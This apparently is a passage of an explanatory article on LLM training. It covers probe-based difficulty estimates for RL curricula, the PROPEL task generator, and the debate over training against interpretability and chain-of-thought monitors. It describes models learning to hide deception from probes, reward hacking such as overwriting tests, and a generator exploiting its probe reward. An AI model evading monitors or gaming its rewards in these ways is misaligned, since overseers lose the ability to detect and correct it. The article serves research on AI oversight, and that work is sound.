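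With 8 rollouts and a solve rate of 0.25, the chance that all fail is 0.75^8, or about 0.10, and the chance that all succeed is negligible, so about 90% of groups are mixed. At a solve rate of 0.01, all 8 fail 92% of the time, so only about 8% of groups are mixed. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time is just as unproductive.

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 16 rollouts |
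|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.125 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With groups of eight, it takes about 9 rollouts on average to get one mixed group (one with both correct and incorrect answers) at a solve rate of 0.25, and about 100 at a solve rate of 0.01. Larger groups help with hard problems but also require more rollouts for every other problem.

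The size of the advantages also depends on how many rollouts in the group succeed. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the average absolute value is 0.66. With two, three and four successes, the average rises to 0.87, 0.97 and 1. This favours problems that the policy solves about half the time, although the policy has more room to improve on harder problems.

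Silent groups are common in practice. In one experiment in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy attempted each of 64,000 problems 8 times, and it never solved many of the hard ones during a long stretch of training. Weaker models had more of these unsolved problems. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing methods can't learn from problems that the model always fails or always solves. They add that people spend much effort producing new datasets of suitable difficulty as models improve.

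### The cost of measuring a solve rate

The obvious way to measure a problem's solve rate is to run the policy on it many times. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes making up to 256 attempts at each problem under each of three random seeds, or up to 768 attempts per problem before training begins. Fewer attempts give a less precise estimate. With eight attempts at a problem whose true solve rate is 0.25, the standard error is 0.15, and one time in ten the policy fails all eight, making the problem look impossible. The measurement also goes out of date, because training is meant to change the solve rate.

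A developer can instead filter during training. Dynamic sampling, which *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) uses as its ideal baseline, keeps drawing problems and running the policy on them, and discards any group whose rollouts all receive the same reward, until it has a full batch. Every group in the batch then has mixed rewards, but the developer has still spent compute on the discarded rollouts.

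A probe applied to the question alone could avoid most of this computation. The model processes the prompt once without generating text, and the probe estimates how likely the model is to succeed.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested whether such an estimate is possible. They ran several open models repeatedly on mathematics and coding problems to measure how often each model succeeded. They then trained linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model begins its answer.

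One of their datasets, E2H-AMC, has about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores derived from students' results. This let the team compare difficulty for humans with difficulty for the model on the same problems. They measured each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Probes for human difficulty reached 0.83 to 0.87. Probes for the model's own solve rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64, but still beat a baseline based on word frequencies in the question, which reached 0.25 to 0.47.

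A curriculum needs the model's own solve rate, which is the harder of the two to predict. Difficulty for humans is a poor substitute. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between difficulty for humans and the probe's predicted difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

Longer reasoning also made the model's success harder to predict. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The model made five attempts at each problem, and its most common answer counted as final.

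| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe AUROC | Small network AUROC | Word-frequency AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues infer from the small network's 0.76 that the information is still present at the high setting, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. The evidence for this is mixed. On E2H-AMC, the same kind of network predicted solve rates with a correlation of 0.11 at the high setting, far below the linear probe's 0.40. Another possible cause of the decline is that the model fails few problems at the high setting, which gives the probe few failures to learn from. Whatever the cause, the decline is inconvenient for curricula, because a probe's estimate would save the most compute when reasoning is long.

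The probes' advantage over simple text features also varied. On coding problems, the probe for a small Qwen coding model had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for word frequencies. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text would have been a stronger baseline than word counts.

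Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route questions among models of different cost, not to select training problems. On the MATH benchmark, routing matched the accuracy of the best single model while cutting inference cost by 70%.

*Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies a difficulty probe to a related decision, how many answers to sample for each question. In self-consistency, a standard way to improve accuracy, a model answers the same question many times and returns the most common answer. Sampling forty answers to an easy question is wasteful. The paper's method, ACTSC, samples one answer if the probe predicts that the question is easy, and otherwise keeps sampling until the recent answers agree.

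To build the probe, the team took the easiest and hardest problems in MATH, which people had graded from level 1 to level 5, and looked for neurons whose average activity differed between the two groups. A linear classifier then used those neurons' values at the last token of the question. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of 6.7 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 66.7% for full self-consistency. The probe accounts for only part of that reduction, because a method without a probe that stopped once 95% of the answers agreed used 11.3 samples.

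On the harder AIME competition problems, ACTSC cut the number of samples by 25% to 55%. Accuracy was the same as with 40 samples in three of the six comparisons, higher in one and lower in two. Each AIME test had only 30 problems, and each of these differences was a single problem.

A wrong estimate does little harm here, because the model answers the question either way. ACTSC's probe learned human difficulty levels and estimates whether a problem is hard in general, so it would be less suitable for a curriculum. A developer choosing training problems needs to know which ones the policy being trained sometimes solves.

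### Curricula that work without a probe

A probe also has to improve on information that training already produces. Each time the policy trains on a problem, the developer learns how many attempts succeeded and can use that count when the problem comes up again. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* describes a method that keeps a running estimate of each problem's solve rate and favours problems with estimates near 0.5. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) observes that selection methods have different aims but all need an estimate of the policy's current performance.

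Choosing better training problems does not always produce a better model. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses problems with measured solve rates near 0.5. The model improved faster at first, but with aggressive reuse it could level off sooner, and the ordinary training run eventually caught up.

*VI-CuRL* (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) builds a curriculum from the policy's confidence, defined through entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A problem's score is one minus the average entropy over its rollouts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Early in training, the policy learns only from the highest-scoring problems, about a fifth of each batch, and this share grows until it covers the whole batch.

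The two authors compared this method with training on all the problems and with two curricula, VCRL and AdaRFT, that depend on checked answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the reward came from checking the model's answers against the true ones.

| Model | No curriculum | VCRL | AdaRFT | VI-CuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 34.6% |
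| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 15.2% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 43.0% |

VI-CuRL had the highest average for every model, though some of its leads were no larger than the spread between runs. The curricula based on checked answers did worse than no curriculum in five of their eight comparisons. These results come from the VI-CuRL paper's own runs of competing methods, so they are weak evidence that measured difficulty is a bad guide, but they show that a curriculum can make training worse.

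Confidence helped most when no checker was available. When the most common answer was treated as correct, ordinary training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed to an average accuracy of 0.1%, while VI-CuRL reached 34.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model didn't collapse under ordinary training, and VI-CuRL raised its average accuracy only from 41.8% to 43.4%.

VI-CuRL does not save the compute spent on rollouts, because it calculates confidence from rollouts that the policy has already generated. A probe on the question could reject a problem before the policy attempts it. Choosing problems by confidence is also different from choosing those that give mixed groups. A policy may be confident because it always solves the problem or because it always makes the same mistake, and both cases give silent groups when a checker sets the reward. Cai and Sugiyama argue for starting with high-confidence problems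 because the updates are less noisy. When the policy trained on a fifth of the batch, the variance of the updates was 20% to 45% lower than on the full batch.

For some tasks, a program can write new problems and set their difficulty directly. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three letters and lengthening the words whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster and finished with a higher score than one that practised on all lengths from the start. *Frontier Learning* (2026) extends the idea to programs whose many settings have no obvious order of difficulty. It uses rollout results to search for settings that produce useful training problems.

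There is also a case for leaving selection to the training process. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified one-layer model and found that a mixture of difficulties produces its own curriculum. The model first gets a signal from the easier problems, and learning them brings slightly harder ones within reach. This works when difficulty rises smoothly, but with large gaps between levels, progress stalls for long periods and then jumps. Their experiments on multiplication with different numbers of digits showed the same pattern.

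The case for probes is therefore weakest when the developer has a fixed pool of problems and rollouts take little compute, because a few passes through the pool provide solve rates with no extra compute. The case is stronger for problems that no model has attempted yet, particularly when each attempt is slow. Software-engineering tasks newly written by a second model meet both conditions.

### Training a model to write problems

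*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* introduces PROPEL, which trains a task generator with a probe instead of live solver attempts. It adapts the reward method of *Features as Rewards*. Six of PROPEL's seven authors work at Vmax and one at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study of early answers by Boppana and colleagues.

The team tested PROPEL on three kinds of task. In mathematics, the generator wrote competition-style problems. In coding, it wrote a short Python function, ten inputs and a hint, and the solver had to reproduce the function from the hint and five worked examples. In software engineering, the generator inserted a bug into a real code repository to make a passing test fail, and the solver had to repair it, which can take tens of minutes per attempt.

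First, an untrained generator wrote a pool of tasks, and the solver attempted each mathematics or coding task eight times. The team labelled a task positive if the solver succeeded one, two or three times, and negative otherwise. For software engineering, the solver attempted each task three times, and the team counted one or two successes as positive.

Next, they passed each task through a frozen copy of the generator and trained a probe on its activations to predict the label. For mathematics and coding, the generator was Qwen3.5-4B and the solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the probe used one model's activations to predict another model's success. For software engineering, Qwen3.5-27B was both the generator and the solver.

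The team then trained the generator by reinforcement learning. A program first checked that each new task was valid, for example that the code ran or the bug broke a test. The generator received a reward of −0.2 for an invalid task. For a valid one, the reward was the probe's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. No solver ran during this stage. Afterwards, the team ran the solver on fresh tasks from the trained generator to measure how many fell in the target band.

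The probes were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a classifier gets right, ranged from 0.59 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of the error is unavoidable because the labels are noisy, so even someone who knew every task's true solve rate would get some labels wrong. A task with a true solve rate of 0.25 has between one and three successes in eight attempts only 79% of the time, while a task with a solve rate of 0.6 has that many 17% of the time.

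A weak probe can still be a useful reward if its errors are mostly random, because training averages them out over thousands of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in the target band before and after training, and the share in the most common topic. For software engineering, the last two columns show the share of bugs in the most frequently edited file.

| Task and solver | In band, before | In band, after | Largest topic, before | Largest topic, after |
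|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 3B | 10.1% | 20.0% | 32% | 74% |
| Coding, 7B | 5.3% | 12.6% | 29% | 67% |
| Mathematics, 3B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 61% | 75% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16.6% | 27.9% | 61% | 52% |
| Software, training repositories | 21.8% | 26.6% | 74% | 69% |
| Software, unseen repositories | 9.8% | 19.6% | 61% | 72% |

The mathematics figures cover only problems on which two other models, each answering twice, agreed on the solution. This check provides a reference answer, but it also removes problems that are too hard or too unclear for those models.

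### Where the gains come from

The coding results count every task the generator wrote, including invalid ones. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%, so some of the doubling comes from the generator writing fewer invalid tasks, which doesn't require a probe. Among valid tasks, the share in the target band rose from 15% to 22% with that solver and from 8% to 14% with the 7-billion-parameter solver.

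Counting only valid tasks also shrinks the transfer gain on coding. When the same probe and frozen Qwen model were used to train a different generator, Mistral-7B, its share of coding tasks in the band rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, but validity also rose, from 39.6% to 67.4%. Among valid tasks, the share in the band rose only from 13% to 14%. The transfer looks more convincing on mathematics, where the share rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, although the problems became less varied.

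For software engineering, the team did only one training run and tested few bugs. On unseen repositories, 6 of the untrained generator's 61 bugs (10%) were in the band, compared with 29 of the trained generator's 148 (20%). A standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain the doubling. The evidence for the smaller gain on the training repositories is weaker still, with a p-value of about 0.3.

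The bugs clearly became harder. On unseen repositories, the share that the solver always fixed fell from 72% to 20%, but the share that it never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. A bug that the solver never fixes gives a silent group, just as a trivial one does. One possible cause is that the software-engineering probe was linear. If the activations represent difficulty along a single direction, a linear score can only rise or fall along it, so it can't peak at intermediate difficulty. Since most of the negatives were bugs that the solver had fixed easily, such a probe could learn to reward harder bugs, even those that the solver can't fix.

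In the coding domain, the team also trained a generator on the solver's real results. That run used 53,664 solver attempts and reached 14.0% in the band, whereas PROPEL reached 20.0% with 22,592 attempts, all made before training. The probe's approximate signal probably did better than the true one because of silent groups. The true signal only marks whether a task is in the band, and when 15% of valid tasks are, a group of four valid tasks contains none about half the time, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from. The probe gives each task a different score, so the generator can learn from every group. Consistent with this, the generator trained on real results improved almost entirely by writing fewer invalid tasks, and the share of its valid tasks in the band stayed at about 15%.

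The saving in solver attempts may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 22,592 attempts equal eight for each of 2,824 tasks, which is 80% of the 3,530 tasks in the balanced dataset. The count therefore seems to omit the tasks set aside for validation and testing, and the surplus negatives dropped to balance the data. If 15% of valid tasks in the original pool were positive, finding the 1,765 positives would have taken some 93,000 attempts on about 11,600 tasks. PROPEL would then need more attempts than the alternative for one training run, and fewer only if the developer reused the labels for several.

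A developer could also use the probe to filter tasks instead of training the generator. Suppose the probe for the 3-billion-parameter solver were 65% accurate on both positives and negatives. Discarding the valid tasks it classified as negative would leave about 40% of the valid tasks. Of those, 25% would be in the band, compared with 22% for the trained generator. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, the same estimate gives 12%, compared with 14% for the trained generator. Filtering requires the generator to write more tasks, which takes little compute for short puzzles but much more for bugs that take dozens of steps to insert. The advantage of filtering is that it doesn't reward any model for producing tasks the probe classifies as positive.

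### Choosing a probe that gives a usable reward

A probe can classify existing tasks well and still be useless in training if it gives nearly the same score to everything the generator writes. The team therefore chose a probe based on accuracy, calibration, and the variance of the reward over 512 outputs of the untrained generator.

They checked this test in short training runs with 12 probes. The correlation between the reward's variance and its later growth was 0.74 overall, 0.95 among the six mathematics probes, and −0.20 among the six coding probes. They conclude that the test can rule out a probe with very low variance but cannot rank the better ones.

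Even the overall correlation needs some caution, because the variance includes the fixed penalty for invalid tasks. A third of the untrained generator's coding tasks were invalid, compared with about 3% of its mathematics problems. The coding rewards may have varied more, and grown more, partly because the generator had more invalid output to eliminate.

### How the generator exploited the probe

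After training, the generator wrote a much narrower range of coding tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, about 74% of them involved sorting or ordering, whereas the largest topic before training had made up 32%. The probe was trained on a varied pool in which some kinds of task were in the band more often than others. Once its score became the reward, the generator could get a higher reward by writing the same kind of task repeatedly. The probe scores each task separately, so it could not penalise this repetition.

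In one of the team's examples, the function sorts a list, computes running totals, and returns the last total, which is the sum of the list. The solver succeeded on two of eight attempts, so the task counts as a success for PROPEL, but it is unclear what a model would learn from it.

A stronger KL penalty kept the generator closer to its original behaviour and reduced the collapse, but it also left fewer tasks in the band. With a weak penalty, the mathematics run collapsed completely.

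The main remedy was to train two probes and reward each task with the lower of their scores, so that a task had to score well on both. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, the largest topic's share fell from 67% to 54%, and the share of tasks in the band fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. With the smaller solver, the largest topic's share fell from 74% to 69%, well within the variation between runs, and the share in the band fell from 20.0% to 17.3%. The drops in the share in the band erased between a quarter and two fifths of the improvement over the untrained generator, and the generator still wrote far more tasks on one topic than before training.

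The team had more success with a second probe trained on the first one's mistakes. Its negative examples were valid tasks that the first probe had scored highly but that fell outside the band, plus tasks from the overused topic. When the generator trained on the lower of the two probes' scores, the largest topic's share returned to 32%, about where it started, and 15.3% of tasks were in the band, which kept about half of the original gain. The result comes from a single run, and finding the mistakes requires new solver attempts.

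The second probe was not useful by itself. A generator trained on it alone shifted to writing simple string manipulation tasks, and the solver got 89% of the generator's tasks right on all eight attempts.

### Whether the tasks would help a solver learn

PROPEL kept its solver fixed. The team mentions setting aside bugs for later solver training but reports no such training. The results therefore show that a probe can change the difficulty of generated tasks, but not whether training on those tasks would improve a model. A model might learn less from a narrow set of sorting puzzles at the right solve rate than from a varied set with more groups of attempts that give no training signal.

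Training the solver would also make the probe out of date. A task that the solver gets right once in four attempts today may be trivial after a few hundred updates, but the probe would still reward the generator for writing it. The team names this as an open problem, and a Stanford course project provides some evidence that it matters. Saraiya trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles and used rollouts to find the problems at the edge of its ability. Updating that set during training gave a success rate 7.5 points higher than fixing it at the start. To keep up with the solver, PROPEL would need to collect new attempts and train a new probe at intervals, and each round would reduce the computation saved by using a probe.

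## The case for keeping probes out of training

PROPEL rewarded the task generator with a probe's score, but could still run the solver afterwards and count how many tasks had the right difficulty. A developer who uses a probe to look for deception usually has no equally direct check on its results. Many AI safety researchers therefore believe that developers should use such a probe only to check a model, and never let its score influence training.

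The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave this view its best-known name in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is that developers may train on a model's output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on what an interpretability tool finds about that process. Developers need the tool to discover misbehaviour, and he argues that training on its findings teaches the model to defeat the tool.

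Mowshowitz quotes an earlier version of the argument from a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky wrote that such training produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A developer still has to find out how much of each the training has produced.

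### The argument in steps

Every training signal is a proxy. Developers want a model to be honest in situations they can't observe, so they train on something they can measure, such as a grader's opinion of an answer or a probe's score. These measurements usually, but not always, match what developers want.

If training penalises activations that a probe flags as deceptive, a model can avoid the penalty either by being honest or by being deceptive without triggering the probe. Which outcome training produces depends on which is easier to reach from the starting model, and on other parts of the reward.

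*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) explains that once developers have trained on a proxy, they should expect the model to score well on it even if the model is misaligned. A good score after training is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been before. The post still favours using some proxies in training but recommends keeping others for evaluation.

In a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the safety researcher Bronson Schoen points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, which comes earlier in the causal process, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the activations may just have stopped showing it, and there is no earlier stage to check.

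Repeated training can produce this result even if the model never learns to hide anything. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Suppose each round of ordinary training introduces ten faults, a probe detects nine of them, and the developer trains those nine away. After ten rounds, the model has ten faults, and the probe detects none of them even though it is no worse than it was at the start.

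### What a passed test is worth

The cost of losing a check can be calculated. Suppose that one model in ten finishes training with a hidden fault, and that a probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models. The other 865 models pass, and 10 of those are faulty, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of having the fault. In general:

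P(fault | pass) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the share of models with the fault, r is the probe's recall and f is its false positive rate.

Now suppose the developer trains against the probe, and this cuts the probe's recall to 20% without removing any faults. The probe misses 80 of the 100 faulty models, and 935 models pass in total. A passing model has about an 8.6% chance of being faulty, only slightly below the 10% chance before any test.

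That assumption is pessimistic, because the training might instead have removed most of the faults and left the probe as accurate as before. The table compares the two outcomes.

| Effect of training | Faulty models per 1,000 | Models flagged | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against the probe | 100 | 135 | 1.2% |
| Faults remain, recall falls to 20% | 100 | 65 | 8.6% |
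| Most faults disappear, recall stays at 90% | 18 | 65 | 0.2% |

In both cases, the developer sees the number of flagged models fall from 135 to 65, so the probe alone can't show whether a passing model has a 0.2% or an 8.6% chance of a fault. Training against the probe could be worthwhile even if it greatly reduced recall. If recall fell to 20% but the share of faulty models fell below about 1.4%, a passing model would be safer than one that passed the original test. But the developer would need another measurement to know this.

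### Rejecting a model instead of training it to pass

A developer who keeps a probe out of training can still act on its alarms by discarding a model that fails and training another one. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that this is fundamentally different from training against a detector, even though both favour models that pass.

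In MacDermott's example, 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a failing model's weights can make it pass without making it aligned. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the final model to pass but to have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead discards each failing model and tries another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This figure follows from the test's original error rates, which discarding models doesn't change.

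He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. The test works on strangers, but not if they have seen the sentence and a large prize advertised in advance, because anyone can look up the translation.

Discarding models that fail the test requires extra training runs. Only 18% of the models in MacDermott's example pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average. In the earlier example, where one model in ten is faulty, 86.5% pass and most developers would need only one run. A commenter on the post pointed out that retraining also helps less if the methods tend to fail for the same reason. MacDermott concedes that a weak test does little when alignment is rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, discarding failures raises the chance of alignment to only 2%.

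Real developers also use the results of failed attempts to choose the next one, so they optimize against the test to some extent. MacDermott accepts this but says that machine learning researchers find overfitting to a validation test much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial proxies for alignment. It argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when held back for testing, so developers have to decide case by case.

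### How strict the rule should be

Mowshowitz interprets his rule broadly. He counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one as pressure on the monitor. If a developer fixes a coding task after a monitor catches a model cheating on it, cheating that the monitor can detect becomes less common, but cheating that it misses still earns rewards. OpenAI has raised the same possibility, although it said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

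The rule is hard to follow when taken this far. It would forbid screening, and even discarding a failed model would count as slight pressure, but a developer benefits from an alarm only by acting on it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a narrower red line. He sees no strong reason in principle to allow training on behaviour while forbidding training on written reasoning, since good behaviour in training is also only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He wants developers to keep at least one test out of training, and not to train on "anything remotely similar to it either". He would prefer several such tests and considers the chain of thought the best candidate. His rule would therefore allow a probe in the reward if another, sufficiently different test remained outside training.

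It is hard to judge whether a reserved check differs enough from the probe used in training. Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains against one probe and reserves another with the same error rates. If the reserved probe keeps its recall of 90%, a pass still leaves a 1.2% chance of a fault. If its recall falls to 55% because the two probes rely on similar features of the activations, a pass leaves a 5% chance. Two probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer are more likely to fail together than a probe and a behavioural test. Holding a check out of training is therefore not enough without some evidence that it fails in different cases from the training probe.

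Others reject a general ban for different reasons. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) grew out of a comment in which he used human compassion as an example of rewards that depend on internal states. People can feel for a distant friend because they believe the friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs as well as to what the person sees. Byrnes thinks some AI designs could safely connect internal states to rewards in a similar way, but that others would make the problem worse.

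The argument for reserving probes as held-out checks also has little force against the curricula in the previous section. A probe that estimates how often a model solves a mathematics problem saves computation but does not check the model's honesty, so if training makes the probe unreliable, the developer loses only that saving. The argument is strongest for probes that detect deception, sabotage or cheating.

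### The parallel with written reasoning

As with probes, developers have had to decide whether to use a model's chain of thought in training or only for monitoring. In a March 2025 paper, OpenAI reported that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can lead the model to hide them and keep misbehaving. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on this reasoning, and its practice is to hide it from the automated graders that set rewards.

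Companies do not always manage to follow such a rule. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines an OpenAI study of models whose graders had seen the chain of thought by mistake. Redwood reports that OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and found no effect on the score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

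Redwood Research calls this moderately strong evidence that the accidents did no important damage, because it rules out a very large and easily measured effect. The result suggests that brief or weak exposure does not necessarily ruin a check. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a reward that directly penalises bad reasoning throughout training.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can put training pressure on many properties they meant to reserve for evaluation, and then be badly misled by the results. A company that used some probes in its rewards and reserved others would have to track which probes each training run used, and any data selected with them.

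The chain of thought may also become less useful for reasons unrelated to graders. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several, including penalties for long reasoning, larger models that depend less on written steps, and new architectures that don't write their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability makes this a current concern. Developers lose more by also training on the activations when they can learn less from the text.

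The parallel between probes and chain-of-thought monitoring is imperfect. A developer can fit a new probe after training, using different examples or another layer, but can't obtain a second chain of thought from the same model that training hasn't affected. However, a probe's failure is harder to notice, because people can read a chain of thought and judge it for themselves but can't do the same with several thousand activation values.

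### The criticism of Goodfire

The dispute became more heated in February 2026, when Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He described current AI development as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and try again. He wanted to use interpretability to steer models during training instead.

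Critics replied that guess-and-check is one of the best assurances that developers have not trained a model's internals to look good. They also worried about Goodfire's commercial incentives. Much of the industry's money is in training the most advanced models, so they expected Goodfire's techniques to be used there, either through direct sales or because a large AI company bought Goodfire.

McGrath answered that he would endorse the technique for a potentially risky training run only if researchers found a strong way to keep training and testing separate. He thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers, since they would demand exclusivity and could build the tools themselves. But he would not promise to refuse them, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or, eventually, a training method that had met a high standard of evidence. Under this answer, safety depends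 on Goodfire's judgement of when that standard has been met, which the critics did not want to leave to a company with a product to sell. Critics repeated the accusation in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test version of a training platform, Silico, and used it to reproduce the probe-based rewards of *Features as Rewards*.

Schoen is concerned about the whole industry because he expects AI companies to adopt any technique that is useful enough unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide misbehaviour. He calls this an inverted burden of proof. If training against a probe appeared to eliminate reward hacking, a company might use it without an independent detector to check whether the cheating had stopped.

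Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and defends research on such training, thinks outside researchers could easily test a technique for this kind of harm. He also expected the engineering work to slow adoption, because AI companies are reluctant to complicate their training systems. When a commenter asked why a company couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward late in training, Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying" to build. A commenter replied that the changes would take at most a few days. Engineering difficulty therefore offers little protection, at least against this version.

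### Whether probes are good enough to reserve

Nanda's more serious objection is that interpretability has not yet proved useful as a test. He says he does not trust any existing lie detector and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments is still experimental. In his reply to Schoen, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he makes an exception for probes that detect misuse. He also points out that "model internals" covers many tools. If training breaks a linear probe for one concept, nonlinear probes and probes for other concepts may still work. He fears that a taboo on such training would stop promising research to protect a test that may never work.

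The earlier calculation supports part of this objection. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. If a probe for hidden faults performed equally well, a pass would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 6%. Losing such a probe would matter much less to a developer than losing one that caught 90% of faults.

Those who want to keep probes out of training can answer that more is at stake than probes' current accuracy, because researchers are still improving probes and training on them could make that work harder. If a probe stops raising alarms after training, researchers mostly can't tell whether the model has been fixed or the probe no longer detects the problem, so they can't easily learn which probes are reliable. Nanda's other tools help only if developers keep some of them out of training and confirm that they still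 work, which is what Kokotajlo's rule requires.

Keeping a probe out of training also leaves a developer free to train on it later. After training on it, the developer can recover the original check only by going back to an earlier copy of the model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* therefore proposes that any company that trains on interpretability tools should also publish the version of the model from before that training, and make it as widely available as the new one.

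## The case for using probe scores as rewards

People who defend training with probes argue that good behaviour is hard to specify. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that a safe model has to do what its developers want in unusual settings, where they struggle to define good behaviour exactly. He suggests that some goals may be much easier to specify through the model's internals. His examples are whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was training or watching it. Two models that give identical answers in training can differ on both points, but a reward based only on answers would be the same for both.

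### Why a model might learn the intended behaviour

Nanda agrees with the critics that every training signal is a proxy, but he sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on a proxy taken from the activations if developers may train on a proxy for good behaviour. Researchers don't yet have the evidence to tell whether it does harm. He compares this to the question of whether to train on the chain of thought. The chain of thought and the final answer are both text that the model produces, so it wasn't obvious in advance that training on one would be riskier than training on the other.

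A commenter on his post adds that developers may have done something similar for years. Reward models, which score a policy's answers in much ordinary training, have often been language models with a linear layer on top, which makes them close to a linear probe on the last layer. The commenter sees no sign that these models seriously damaged interpretability. The comparison is loose because a reward model is usually a separate network from the policy, so it is more like a probe on a frozen copy of the policy than one on the policy's own activations.

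Nanda's main technical argument is that training tends to find the easiest way to increase reward. If a model can do well at a task only by fooling the probe, the probe has to withstand every way of fooling it that training finds. If the model can also do well honestly, the requirement is much weaker, because fooling the probe only has to be harder to learn than the honest method.

Penalising cheating with a probe could encourage honesty on some problems and evasion on harder ones. Suppose a model can pass its coding tests by writing working code or by overwriting the tests, and a probe penalises overwriting. Writing working code may be the easier way to keep the reward when the model can solve the problem, but when the problem is far beyond its ability, it can get the reward only by cheating in a way the probe misses.

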